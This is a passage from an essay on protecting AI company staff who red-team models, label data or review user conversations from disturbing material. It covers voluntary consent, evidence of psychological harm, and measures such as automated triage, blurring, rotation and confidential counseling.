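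Secrecy will have limits in a team of twelve, since the manager may well notice who spent Friday on what. The coordinator can hide refusals better by recruiting from several teams and assigning all of Friday's tasks, so managers know only that their people were busy. If this isn't possible, the company should say so and not promise secrecy it can't keep.

An invitation to the twelve might then read as follows:

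> On Friday from 10 to 3 we need people to try to make the new model write racist and sexual abuse. You would type and read a lot of it, but there are no images. This is not part of your job and won't count in your review. We also need people to test tax questions and dates. Reply to me by Thursday noon with which test you'd like. If you'd rather skip the abuse test, just write "tax" or "dates". I won't tell your manager who chose what.

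### When all twelve say yes

Suppose one person in five would rather not do a task and is free to decline. In a team of twelve, two or three people would decline on average, and the chance that all twelve agree is 0.8^12, or about 7 percent. A manager who hears twelve yeses should therefore suspect that some of them were reluctant.

The strength of this warning depends on how often reluctant people would agree under pressure. If nine out of ten did, each team member would have a 98 percent chance of agreeing, and all twelve would agree about 78 percent of the time. That would make unanimous agreement about eleven times as likely under pressure as without it.

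The one-in-five figure is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If only one person in twenty would rather decline, a team of twelve who are free to refuse will all agree 54 percent of the time, so the manager learns almost nothing from their agreement. A company can get a better figure by asking staff anonymously, after several tests, whether they would have preferred other work. The check is also weak for small groups. Even at one in five, three people who are free to refuse will all agree about half the time, so a company with small teams should count refusals over many requests.

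Multiplying the probabilities assumes that answers are independent, so knowing one person's answer doesn't help predict another's. Shared taste can break this assumption even when nobody is pressured. Suppose that in half of all teams only 5 percent of people mind the task, because they chose this kind of work, and in the other half 35 percent do. On average, one person in five still minds, but the chance that everyone in a randomly chosen team of twelve agrees rises from 7 to 27 percent.

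People also influence each other. Wenzhou-Kean University's *Research in the Workplace* (2024) warns that employees may feel pressure to join a study if everyone else in the department is doing so. In a show of hands, refusing becomes more awkward with each person who agrees. This too makes unanimity more common, but unanimity produced by pressure shouldn't reassure the manager. Collecting answers privately helps to distinguish it from real agreement. If a team always agrees in meetings but three people refuse by email, the meetings were making it hard to refuse. But a few refusals don't prove that everyone else was free to refuse, since they may have come from the people with the most secure jobs.

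### Renewing consent and stopping midway

Agreeing to take part one Friday doesn't commit someone to every Friday. The coordinator should ask again when the content gets worse, the sessions get longer, or the company finds a new use for the recordings. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material, but that this had changed by the summer of 2025, and one person who worked on image generation was told it was fine to label AI nudes. An employee who had been comfortable with the earlier rule would have needed a new chance to say no.

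For repeated work, consent can also expire, say after a month, so that only people who sign up again continue. A tired red-teamer can then stop by doing nothing, whereas if everyone stayed on the list until they asked to leave, she would have to start an uncomfortable conversation.

Even with a good description, people can't know exactly how they will react, so they also need a way to stop during a session. A skip button is enough for someone who wants to avoid only one item, but someone who wants to stop altogether should be able to send the coordinator a single word and move to the other task, without giving a reason or losing credit for the day. The company also has to decide in advance what happens to the work she has already done. It has a good reason to keep the record of a serious weakness she found, but it can delete her name or her recording. Northeastern suggests that participants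 create a code that only they can reproduce, which would let the company find and delete their records without knowing who they are.

xAI's request for its tutors' faces and voices in April 2025 went wrong at almost every one of these steps, judging by accounts of the Wall Street Journal's investigation. Before the meeting about the project, the company reportedly asked the tutors to sign a form granting it a perpetual license to use their likeness, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data*. At the meeting nobody told them whether they could opt out. When several employees asked how they could withdraw their agreement, the project leader referred them to the contacts listed on a slide, MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion* reports. The note that called providing such data a job requirement came a week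 later.

Some of the tutors were later put off by how sexualized the resulting character was. They had known that xAI was building avatars, but people would want to hear about a sexualized one before letting a company use their faces. People also can't withdraw from training data nearly as easily as from a day of testing, because deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. A company that can't undo its use of a recording should say so before collecting it. An xAI spokesperson, asked about the Journal's report, replied "Legacy Media Lies" without saying what was wrong with it.

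Staff who can only pause data collection cannot refuse it, as Meta's keystroke logging shows. In June 2026, Meta introduced 30-minute pauses that let staff hide a sensitive task, but the logging then resumed. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026) reports that employees had worried the logging would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and that opponents said the pauses did not go far enough. More than 1,800 people eventually signed the petition against the program. Meta has since indicated that taking part would be optional if it brought the program back.

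### Whether well-paid staff can simply leave

A skeptic might say that all this is unnecessary for people with some of the best-paid jobs in the world, because an engineer who finds a request intolerable can work somewhere else. Some people do leave, such as a former xAI worker who, according to Tangermann in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, quit over the amount of upsetting material. A researcher with three competing offers is also in a much better position to refuse than most employees.

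But leaving means giving up a lot to avoid one Friday's work, especially for someone who would lose unvested shares or the right to stay in the country. Layoffs can add to the pressure. xAI laid off 500 workers in the same month that Tangermann described the complaints. When a Meta employee asked in April 2026 about opting out of the keystroke logging, the chief technology officer replied that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop". Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the company confirmed its mass layoffs that same week. It also notes that employees could technically opt out by moving to Europe, where privacy and labor laws prevented Meta from running the program.

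The phone experiments are also evidence against the skeptic's view. Participants had no job to lose and could have refused with almost no consequences, yet nearly all of them complied. High pay may give an engineer enough savings to quit, but it doesn't make it easy to tell a friendly manager that she would rather not take part.

Meta's employees won concessions without resigning, which suggests that well-paid staff have some power when they act together. But they needed a petition and weeks of protest to get a half-hour pause, and Meta suspended the program only after the internal data leak. That much effort isn't feasible for a new hire who wants to skip one afternoon of red-teaming.

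## Judging how much psychological harm the work may do

A company that warns its staff about a disturbing test should know roughly how likely the test is to harm them. Nobody can yet give it a reliable figure, since most research concerns social media moderators. Researchers know more about how such work harms people, which at least helps planners tell riskier tasks from milder ones.

### How disturbing material affects people

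The most familiar problem is material that people can't stop thinking about. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had red-teamed AI systems, wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 about a dead face hanging by its hair from a fist. Pendse and colleagues quote their prediction that they would remember it "for way too long". A tester who sees one such scene may forget it within a week, but a tester who sees them repeatedly has more to forget and less time to forget each one before the next.

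People who view or hear about harm done to others can develop trauma symptoms, known as secondary traumatic stress. They may have nightmares, avoid reminders of the material, or feel constantly on guard. One content worker told Zhang and colleagues that they could no longer watch or listen to stories involving child endangerment, gore or severe violence. DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, includes repeated exposure at work among its criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and Gillespie and colleagues note that moderators have relied on this in lawsuits against their employers. But the criteria concern actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. An engineer who has nightmares about a murder a model made up may not meet them, and her employer shouldn't take the lack of a diagnosis to mean she is well.

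Moral injury is lasting distress from doing or witnessing something that violates one's values. It tends to involve guilt or shame more than fear. A definition by the psychologist Brett Litz, which Pendse and colleagues cite, also covers failing to prevent such an act. Someone who reads a suicidal message hours after the user sent it may therefore feel guilty even though she could not have helped.

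Other people become numb. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that they now felt less empathy and compassion, and another felt both hardened and hypersensitive. A third worried that being hardened to harmful content can cloud a person's judgment. So the tester who seems to cope best may have stopped noticing how bad the model's answers are.

The material can also be about the person reading it. A red-teamer in the same study wanted a diverse team, not one "full of white guys", but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have a long-term effect. A manager who gives all the antisemitic prompts to the team's only Jewish engineer, because she will spot more of the problems, is also giving her the worst of the work. The work also distresses some people who never agreed to do it. One interviewee saw colleagues' screens while walking through the office, and compared seeking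 comfort from family at home to exposing them to second-hand smoke.

### When the tester helps to create the material

Unlike a moderator, who judges posts that other people wrote, a red-teamer has to get the model to write such material. Gillespie and colleagues point out that, besides playing the attacker, she may have to invent the attacker's plan and study such people beforehand. One red-teamer whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there, then went through it with the team.

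If the model refuses, the red-teamer tries to think of something that will work better. When she succeeds, the responses she gets are likely to be the worst things she reads all day, and she helped to write them. One red-teamer quoted by Gillespie and colleagues proposed the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Gillespie and colleagues warn that people who can't keep the persona they play separate from themselves may feel guilty or start to think badly of themselves. They compare this to the "loss of self" that undercover police officers sometimes experience. Playing an ordinary user is probably easier. A tester might pose as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice, which may be sad to write but doesn't require cruelty.

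Some evidence from other settings suggests that taking part in something terrible is worse for people than watching it. Pendse and colleagues cite studies in which US veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after the researchers accounted for exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety. But red-teamers don't kill anyone, and they know they are typing to a machine.

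A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment comes closer to their situation. Mel Slater and colleagues asked people to give electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory task. The participants showed physical and behavioral signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. Their stress was milder but still measurable when they could communicate with her only by text. The experiment measured stress during the task, so it isn't evidence of lasting effects such as nightmares a month later.

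One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that working from a prepared list of prompts was reassuring, because "I didn't come up with this", which suggests that it matters who wrote the prompts.

Some people enjoy red-teaming. Pendse and colleagues quote one who calls it "a strategic dance with the AI". They also report that red-teamers in an early Anthropic project felt positively about their tasks when asked about their wellbeing. Those red-teamers were crowdworkers, who could presumably stop taking tasks they disliked, so we can't infer much from their answers about an engineer whose manager assigned the work.

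### A study of people who moderate, label and red-team

Zhang and colleagues carried out their survey and interviews between June and August 2023. They received 67 complete survey responses and interviewed 22 people, some of whom had also taken the survey. They then tested their conclusions in workshops with 14 people. Of the 67 respondents, 51 moderated content and 36 labeled data, and many did both. Only nine red-teamed. Four of the nine did nothing else, one also labeled data, and four did all three kinds of work.

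Fifty-two respondents described themselves as full-time employees, 14 as full-time contractors and one as a part-time employee. The researchers recruited through both outsourcing vendors and technology companies, and deliberately didn't ask respondents who their employer was. The 52 could therefore include both vendors' staff and engineers at AI companies, and nobody can tell how many were checking their own employer's product.

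Red-teamers spent much less time with the material than most of the others did. Their median was 15 hours a week, while 61 percent of the whole sample spent 30 to 40 hours. Their median unbroken stretch was 1.5 hours a day, compared with 3.5 hours for the whole sample. Five of the nine red-teamers also did other content work, so red-teaming itself may have taken even less of their time.

On average, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, at 3.46 out of 5, and rarely had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts, which averaged 2.56 on a seven-point scale. People who spent more time with the material slept worse. The correlation was 0.36 for weekly hours and 0.43 for unbroken hours. Exposure was therefore associated with about 13 and 18 percent of the variation in sleep quality (the squares of the correlations), and most of the variation was related to other factors.

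These estimates are also rough because they come from only 67 people. The higher correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The paper reports only correlations that reached statistical significance, so readers can't tell how many others the researchers tried. People's own ratings of their sleep can't show how many would meet the clinical criteria for depression or PTSD.

The finding most specific to red-teaming is that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves for doing it. This comes from interviewees' descriptions of their work. Only seven of the 22 red-teamed, and the paper doesn't report how many people felt this way. Still, the finding is plausible because red-teamers have to write the abuse themselves. Managers can easily make the feeling worse, for example by telling an engineer in front of the whole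 team that hers was the vilest transcript of the day.

In the workshops, most participants readily confirmed that harmful content causes psychological and physical symptoms. Moral injury was among the three problems they were least likely to recognize. But only one of the 14 participants described themselves as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer, so the workshops provided little evidence about guilt from creating harmful content.

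All the survey respondents said they had access to professional support such as therapy, and 72 percent had used it, compared with five of the nine red-teamers. At that rate, six or seven red-teamers would have used it, a difference of only one or two people. Low use also isn't evidence of good health. One interviewee hadn't felt affected enough to go, but another said the wellbeing sessions weren't for vendor workers. Gillespie and colleagues criticize organizers who called red-teaming events safe because nobody had used the therapists on call.

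### Comparisons with actors, therapists and war photographers

Because there is so little direct evidence, Pendse and colleagues compare each part of red-teaming to a job that resembles it. Actors, like red-teamers, play malicious people. Mental health professionals have to come to terms with their own role in harm that may occur. Conflict photographers record terrible things, much as red-teamers document what a model produced, and content moderators review such things repeatedly. People in these professions have developed ways to protect themselves, and Pendse and colleagues infer that red teams could adapt some of these methods.

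This argument relies on analogies that don't fit perfectly. Unlike an actor playing a murderer, who usually speaks lines someone else wrote, a red-teamer makes up her own. In other respects her work is easier, since a therapist's client is a real person and a photographer may watch someone die. The comparison with actors is probably the most useful, because red-teamers, like actors but unlike moderators, have to step out of a role afterwards. For example, an engineer may spend the afternoon writing as a stalker and then go straight into a planning meeting.

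A planner can use the analogies to think of what might go wrong, but not to estimate how often it will or to show that what helps an actor after a performance would help an engineer after a day of red-teaming.

### Surveys of content moderators

Researchers know more about moderators. According to Pendse and colleagues, past studies of moderators have found insomnia, depression, anxiety, substance use disorders, suicide, and intrusive thoughts about child sexual abuse material. Some moderators came to suspect that being able to do the work meant something was wrong with them. Red-teamers said something similar about being good at their job.

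To estimate how common such problems are, Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators by Ruth Spence and colleagues. According to the survey, 93.1 percent had moderate to severe persistent distress, and those who saw distressing content more often were more distressed.

The 93.1 percent figure is suspect and may be a mistake. Pendse and colleagues write "only 93.1%", although that is nearly everyone, and where they cite the figure they don't name the questionnaire or the score that counted as moderate. A company should check the number against the original survey before using it in a risk assessment.

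People filling in a typical distress questionnaire rate how often they have recently felt tense, hopeless or unable to sleep, and a total score above a certain cut-off counts as moderate or severe distress. The choice of cut-off can greatly change how many people count as distressed. Many people in stressful jobs will exceed a low cut-off without being ill, so the share of moderators above it is much more informative when compared with the share among, say, customer service staff at the same company. Even a high score is only a reason to talk to a clinician, who may or may not diagnose a disorder.

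The link between exposure and distress is more useful to a planner than the headline percentage, because it comes from comparing moderators with one another. The sleep results from Zhang and colleagues are consistent with that link. Together, these findings make it reasonable to expect that halving someone's hours with the material will help, but not that their distress will fall by half.

### What the surveys miss

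A survey that asks people only once can't show that exposure to the material caused their distress. Someone with a harsh manager may work longer hours, and so see more of the material, but sleep badly because of the manager. People who are already distressed may also find the material harder to forget and so report having seen more of it. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to question people before they start the work and several times afterwards.

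Surveys of current workers also leave out those who quit. Suppose a company hires 100 testers and the work seriously distresses 40 of them. Twenty of those 40 quit, as do 6 of the other 60. A survey of the 74 who remain will find 20 distressed, or 27 percent, although the work distressed 40 percent of those who started. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may be biased toward people who stayed in the job.

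Self-selection can push the estimate the other way. If 20 percent of the workforce is distressed, and distressed people are twice as likely as their colleagues to fill in the survey, then 33 percent of respondents will be distressed. But the most distressed may also skip the survey because it reminds them of the material or because they worry that their employer will see their answers. Zhang and colleagues recruited through contacts who passed the survey on to others. Companies that treat their workers badly may have been less willing to pass it on, which would make the work look safer than it is.

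For red-teamers, the small sample is a greater problem than any of this. If 28 percent of all red-teamers had a serious reaction, a random group of nine would still include no one affected about 5 percent of the time. So even if all nine respondents had been perfectly happy, a company couldn't conclude that the work is safe.

### Staff who read users' conversations

AI companies also have people read what their users write. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. It opens with a woman called Sarah, who felt as if her job was to read other people's diaries.

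Readers like her haven't provoked the model into anything, so they have less reason to feel guilty about the text. But a real person wrote the messages, and may be planning a suicide or abusing a child. The xAI team that heard sexual audio from people in their Teslas was also dealing with real people. A reader who keeps finding messages too late to help could suffer moral injury, since Litz's definition includes failing to prevent harm. The backlog probably adds to the strain, because she knows similar messages are still unread. This is an inference from the working conditions, and a press account of one team can't show how many of its members were distressed.

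The content that reviewers look for can also change. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigations team once looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, at a time when the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Adding suicidal messages to what reviewers read would make the work more distressing, even if their titles and hours stayed the same.

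A survey of OpenAI's own employees would miss many of the people who read real ChatGPT conversations, because hundreds of contractors reportedly read them too (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

### How much of this applies to salaried staff

The work should harm an AI company's own staff in much the same ways as it harms content moderators, and more exposure will probably be worse for them too, since a good salary doesn't make a torture scene easier to forget. But moderators' rates of distress shouldn't be assumed to apply to staff. Moderators often screen thousands of graphic images or videos a day, and many lack the employment benefits that would make mental healthcare accessible, as Pendse and colleagues point out. An engineer who red-teams one day a month sees a fraction of that material, usually has better health insurance,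 and has other work to go back to.

A team of engineers new to this work may include more people who react badly to disturbing material than a team of experienced moderators would, because experienced moderators are the ones who didn't quit.

The risk depends heavily on the task. It is probably negligible for capability surveys and low for most trial use. Employees who spend most of the week reading users' most disturbing messages or rating images of abuse do work very similar to content moderation, and a company should expect some of them to suffer serious distress. Specialist red-teamers may spend fewer hours on such material but have to help create it, and nobody has measured whether the shorter hours make up for that.

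The twelve people from the Friday example face five hours of racist and sexual abuse, in text only. Most will probably have an unpleasant day and recover quickly, judging by the short exposure and by how rare nightmares were among respondents who mostly spent 30 hours a week or more on such material. But if one person in fifty reacts badly, the chance that at least one of the twelve will is about 22 percent. The risk is probably higher for someone who has experienced sexual violence or regularly faces racist abuse. The coordinator usually won't know who that is and shouldn't ask, so it is safest to assume that every team includes someone like this.

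## Cutting exposure and supporting the people exposed

Since a coordinator can't know which tester will react badly, the best measures protect everyone without anyone having to ask for help. Occupational safety specialists rank measures on a similar principle. In a noisy factory, the employer should first try to remove the loud machine, then enclose it, then shorten the time people spend near it, and hand out earplugs last, because they protect only the workers who wear them properly. For disturbing material, the equivalent order is to remove the exposure, reduce how much of the material people see, limit the time they spend on it, and support them afterwards.

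*Behind the screen*, a notice from the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), recommends psychological support for people who review online content, along with limited exposure, adequate breaks and better organization of the work. A company in a hurry may be tempted to start with counseling, because it can sign a counseling contract much faster than it can change how it tests.

### Removing the exposure

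The simplest way to spare people disturbing text is not to generate it. Many red-teaming tests only have to show whether the model will comply. If a tester asks for a torture scene and the model starts writing one, two sentences are often enough to answer that, and the company can set the testing tool to cut the output off there. This doesn't work when the company needs to know how bad the full answer gets.

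Companies can also use one model to write thousands of attacks and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to score the tested model's answers. People then read only a sample of the answers, plus those the classifier scores with low confidence. Pendse and colleagues wrote in 2025 that red-teaming still depended largely on people, who use their own experience to anticipate harms. Models have become much more capable since then, so a company should check again before each round which parts still need a person.

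Automated triage sorts material before anyone reads it, whether a person or a program produced it. Social media companies have relied on this less than one might expect. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites X's 2024 transparency report, in which automated systems handled only 0.25 percent of more than two million hate speech removals without human help. That figure reflects one platform's practice in 2024 and doesn't measure what current models could do. *HateBuffer* also cites a reanalysis of a well-known test for detecting toxic comments, in which a classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) once the researchers allowed for how inconsistently people had labeled the comments.

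A company should try a filter on its own material and keep checking what it removes. If someone reads 50 randomly chosen items from the removed pile and finds no mistakes, the error rate in that pile is probably below 6 percent. The check exposes people to some of the material, and so does building the filter, because classifiers usually learn from examples that people have labeled.

### Spreading the hours or cutting them

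Suppose ten people share 120 hours of graphic review a week, or 12 hours each. Their manager could spread the work over forty people, which would cut each person's share to 3 hours but leave the total at 120. Or the company could introduce automated triage that removes 60 percent of the work, leaving 48 hours in total, or 4.8 hours each for the original ten. Which option is safer depends on how harm rises with exposure.

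| | Ten people | Forty people | Ten people with triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per person | 12 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Total hours | 120 | 120 | 48 |
| Expected cases of serious distress, if each weekly hour adds 1 percentage point of risk | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| People at risk, if harm starts above 8 hours | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| People at risk, if harm starts above 4 hours | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| People at risk, if harm starts above 2 hours | 10 | 40 | 10 |

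If risk rises in proportion to hours of exposure, spreading the work across more staff makes it fairer, but the company should expect just as many people to be harmed because the total hours stay the same. If there is a threshold below which the work is harmless, the hours per person matter, and spreading the work prevents harm as long as it brings everyone under the threshold. Spreading ten people's work across forty without getting them below the threshold puts forty people at risk instead of ten.

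Some people may also react badly to even a small amount of the material. If one person in fifty does, the chance of having at least one such person in the group is 18 percent with ten people and 55 percent with forty.

Researchers haven't settled which of these accounts is right. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) found that moderators with more exposure were more distressed. But in *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors and found that daily hours with distressing content did not reliably predict symptoms of PTSD or depression.

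The second result is weak evidence for a threshold. Most of the moderators spent about four hours a day or less on such content, possibly because their employers capped it, so there was little variation to study. Each additional daily hour was associated with 0.64 more points on a PTSD scale where 27.5 suggests a probable diagnosis. The margin of error ran from a 0.64-point decrease to a 1.91-point increase, so working several more hours a day could still have a substantial effect. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that the relationship could be stronger at longer hours.

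Given this uncertainty, the company should first cut the total hours of exposure, then spread the rest among willing people. With triage, sixteen people could cover the remaining 48 hours at 3 hours each. Without triage, keeping each person to 3 hours would take forty people, and a manager who needs thirty more volunteers will probably start pressuring people. Sending the work to an outside contractor would reduce the hours for the company's own staff but not the total.

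The 60 percent reduction also has to come from the graphic material. A filter that removes harmless answers saves time but leaves people with just as much abuse to read, in a more concentrated form. Reviewers are also no better off if their manager fills the freed hours with more review.

### Blurring, grayscale and softened text

When people have to view the material, the company can show them less of it. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, asked online crowdworkers to label nine images each as sexual, graphic or safe. Some saw the images unblurred. Others saw them with a fixed medium or strong blur, or with a strong blur they could remove with a slider, by clicking on small areas, or by hovering over them.

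The medium fixed blur lowered people's accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and the strong one lowered it by about 27. With hovering or clicking, accuracy was almost the same as without any blur. With the slider, it was about 5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the designs significantly changed how long the task took.

The effects on wellbeing were less consistent. Forty percent of those who saw unblurred images agreed that such work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 18 percent in the hover group and 51 percent in the click group, who had to click repeatedly to see enough. Overall exhaustion was significantly lower with hovering than without blur, and people who used the slider reported more positive feelings. But comfort and negative feelings did not differ significantly. The exhaustion questions asked people to imagine doing the work as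 a job when they had reviewed only nine images, three of them safe.

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) reports a trial at Google with real reviewers and review queues. The reviewers worked normally for two weeks, then spent two weeks with images in grayscale (76 people) or blurred (37 people). Grayscale improved reviewers' positive feelings, and they could still flag the most violent images effectively. Blurring worsened reviewers' positive feelings and irritated them. Neither change reduced negative feelings.

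This trial was closer to real work than a test with nine images, but it had no control group. The reviewers may have felt better because they expected the new display to help, or because the second fortnight's images happened to be milder. A more general reason to doubt these tools is that people may picture for themselves whatever a blur hides.

Much of what AI company staff read is text, which hurts through its meaning. Park and colleagues tested a way of softening it. They asked 80 people, 11 of whom had experience as moderators, to judge 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. One group read the originals. For the others, the system hid the target of the hatred, replaced offensive phrases with milder ones, or did both and let people click to see the original.

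The softened comments did not make people feel measurably better. On a scale from -24 (all negative) to +24 (all positive), average feelings fell from 12.0 to 2.0 among those who read the originals, and from 10.4 to -0.3 among those who used the full system. Fatigue rose in every group. Accuracy stayed between 75 and 80 percent, but people who read paraphrased comments spent 26 minutes on the material instead of 18. Even so, three-quarters of the paraphrasing group believed the paraphrasing had protected them. Staff saying they like a protective tool is therefore not good evidence that it works.

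Participants who saw softened comments also rated the hatred as less severe, at about 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.9. AI companies often ask staff to judge severity, so softening a model's answers could make the model look safer than it is. Softening would also do little for red-teamers, who have to write the prompts themselves.

Video and sound have had less testing. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports one online experiment and two controlled studies of people who moderated videos. Of six techniques, a filter that made the videos look like cartoons and pleasant videos shown in between both reduced negative emotions. Das and colleagues recount that Facebook gave its moderators the option to mute audio in 2019, but none of these experiments tested muting on its own. Muting makes sense when a moderator can judge a video from the pictures alone. An xAI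 employee rating sexual audio can't mute it, though she could read a transcript if the tone of voice doesn't matter.

Grayscale and hover blur are cheap and seem to reduce accuracy only slightly, so a company can reasonably offer them as options. The evidence is too weak to justify assigning longer hours to people who have a blur option.

### Time limits, rotation and breaks

Gauthier and colleagues recommend limiting the time people spend on distressing content each day and week, and moving them to other work for longer periods, such as weeks or months. Pendse and colleagues suggest giving each red-teamer a mix of projects, an idea borrowed from social work. These measures are plausible, but neither group tested them.

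A time limit is also easy to undermine. An employee who has to decide for herself when to stop may keep going because the launch is on Thursday and her colleagues are still working. It is better if the tool closes the queue after, say, 90 minutes and the company plans the release around that limit. Managers also shouldn't reward employees for the number of attacks they complete, since that encourages them to work through their breaks.

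How much people have already seen seems to matter more than what they do during breaks. In *Awe versus aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) asked more than 300 experienced moderators to judge 200 invented posts and showed some of them pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks. The pictures had little effect. The longer someone had worked as a moderator, the worse the experience was for them, which the researchers took as a sign that negative emotions accumulate.

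Mental techniques have not done well either. Pendse and colleagues pass on a tip from journalism to imagine bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues tested it in *No evidence of protection* (2026) with 202 online participants doing a simulated moderation task. The technique did not reduce intrusive thoughts or anxiety, or improve mood, and they concluded against recommending it to moderators. The advice may do harm if a manager offers it instead of shorter hours.

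### Debriefing and counseling

Pendse and colleagues propose that red-teamers borrow two practices from actors, de-roling and debriefing. In de-roling, actors remind themselves who they are apart from the character. A red-teamer could, for example, use a separate account and chat program for attacks and log out of both when she finishes. Debriefing means talking with others about how it felt to play the part. A team that has spent the day writing as stalkers would discuss which attacks worked and how it felt when they did.

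Neither practice has been tested on red-teamers in a controlled study. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, advises against psychological debriefing to prevent or treat PTSD. An ordinary conversation among colleagues is different, but NICE's advice is a good reason not to make people relive the worst outputs in a compulsory meeting. People also find it hard to be open with their manager in the room, so a peer should lead the debrief and attendance should be optional.

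The evidence for support from colleagues is somewhat better than the evidence for professional services. *Content moderator coping strategies*, an anonymous survey, found that moderators who sought support from colleagues had less distress and secondary trauma, while using wellbeing services was not associated with any reduction. For *Content Moderators' Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online*, Spence, Harrison and colleagues interviewed 11 moderators who had to view child sexual abuse material, and also found that colleagues were an especially important source of support.

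The survey doesn't show that counseling fails. People often see a counselor because they already feel bad, which can hide any benefit, and moderators who are doing well may find it easier to talk to colleagues. The services may also have been understaffed. Das and colleagues cite a press report of five counselors supporting roughly 450 moderators in Austin, Texas. If each counselor can hold 25 sessions a week, each moderator could have one about every three and a half weeks.

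### Why staff hide distress from their managers

An engineer who has nightmares may worry that if she tells her manager, who decides on her promotion, he will think her fragile and give the next important project to someone else. In a team that admires toughness, she may not tell anyone. Pendse and colleagues describe conflict photographers who talk about their distress in coded phrases because newsrooms attach so much stigma to it. If a manager asks "Is everyone okay?" at the end of a test, the testers will probably say yes, even if some of them are not.

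Rotation can spare employees from having to speak up. If everyone leaves graphic work after four weeks, nobody can infer anything about an employee's health from her leaving it. The company can also appoint someone outside the reporting line who can move people to other tasks without telling their manager why. Pendse and colleagues suggest employing current or former red-teamers part time to spot colleagues who are struggling and direct them to help, a role similar to that of internal ombudspeople at some news organizations.

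Gauthier and colleagues propose regular distress ratings during the work, or automatic detection of warning signs such as slower reactions. The employee would see the feedback, but her employer would not. This matters because a company that could see the ratings might be tempted to use them to decide who is tough enough for the next launch. Even averages can identify someone. A manager who learns that one person on a team of twelve has trouble sleeping can probably guess who it is, so the company should combine results from many teams or not report them.

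None of these arrangements has been tested at an AI company. Default rotation is probably the safest to start with, because it protects even people who don't trust the company.

### Whether employer-paid counseling is private

Staff may also doubt that a counselor paid by the company will keep their sessions confidential. This doubt is reasonable, though nobody seems to have measured how common it is at AI companies. If a Meta employee had booked a therapy session on her work laptop in the spring of 2026, the company's keystroke logging would have been running as she typed. Some companies also offer "wellness coaches", who may not have the same legal duty of confidentiality as licensed therapists.

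A manager's promise of confidentiality isn't enough. The company's contract with an outside counseling provider should limit what the provider can tell the company, and staff should be able to read that part. The provider could report only the company-wide number of sessions and send invoices without names. Staff should be able to book sessions from their own phones and attend them during working hours without giving a reason. The contract must also state the exceptions, since therapists may have to break confidentiality when someone is in serious danger. A counselor who treats an employee should never assess that employee's fitness for the job.

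Better still, employees can find their own therapists and the company can pay through an insurer or a fixed allowance, so that it has no relationship with the therapist. These steps follow from ordinary principles of medical privacy, but no one has tested whether they would lead more AI company staff to seek help.

### When the work is too secret to discuss at home

Confidentiality agreements can cut people off from those who would normally comfort them. BusinessWorld reports that moderators from the Philippines to Turkey can't discuss the exact details of their work because of such agreements. An AI company employee may be under stricter secrecy because the model she is testing hasn't been announced. If her partner asks why she is so quiet, she may not know what she is allowed to say, so it is safest for her to say nothing.

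In the international survey by Gauthier and colleagues, moderators who had talked to more people about some aspect of their job had fewer symptoms of PTSD and depression. The links were modest (standardized coefficients of -0.21 and -0.17, where 0 means no link). In a second sample of 45 people in the United States, the link with depression disappeared, and the one with PTSD was about as strong but could have been due to chance. People may also talk less about their work because they feel worse.

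Still, it costs a company very little to tell people what they may say. Pendse and colleagues point out that agreements covering the weaknesses red-teamers find may not cover how the work made them feel. They suggest that red-teamers from different companies meet in groups that no employer runs. Few people will risk their job on their own reading of a contract, however, so the company should give them written permission, for example:

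> You may tell anyone that you test AI models, what kinds of disturbing material you read, and how it affects you. Please don't name an unreleased model or explain how you got it to fail. You may discuss anything you need to with a doctor or therapist. This permission continues after you leave the company.

The company's lawyers would have to check the wording against its other agreements. Nobody has tested whether such a statement reduces distress, but it removes an obstacle the company created.

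### Care after someone leaves the role

People can still have symptoms after they stop doing the work, and many US employees who leave lose their employer's health insurance or have to pay much more to keep it. An engineer who quit because of the material may also be especially reluctant to email her old manager for help.

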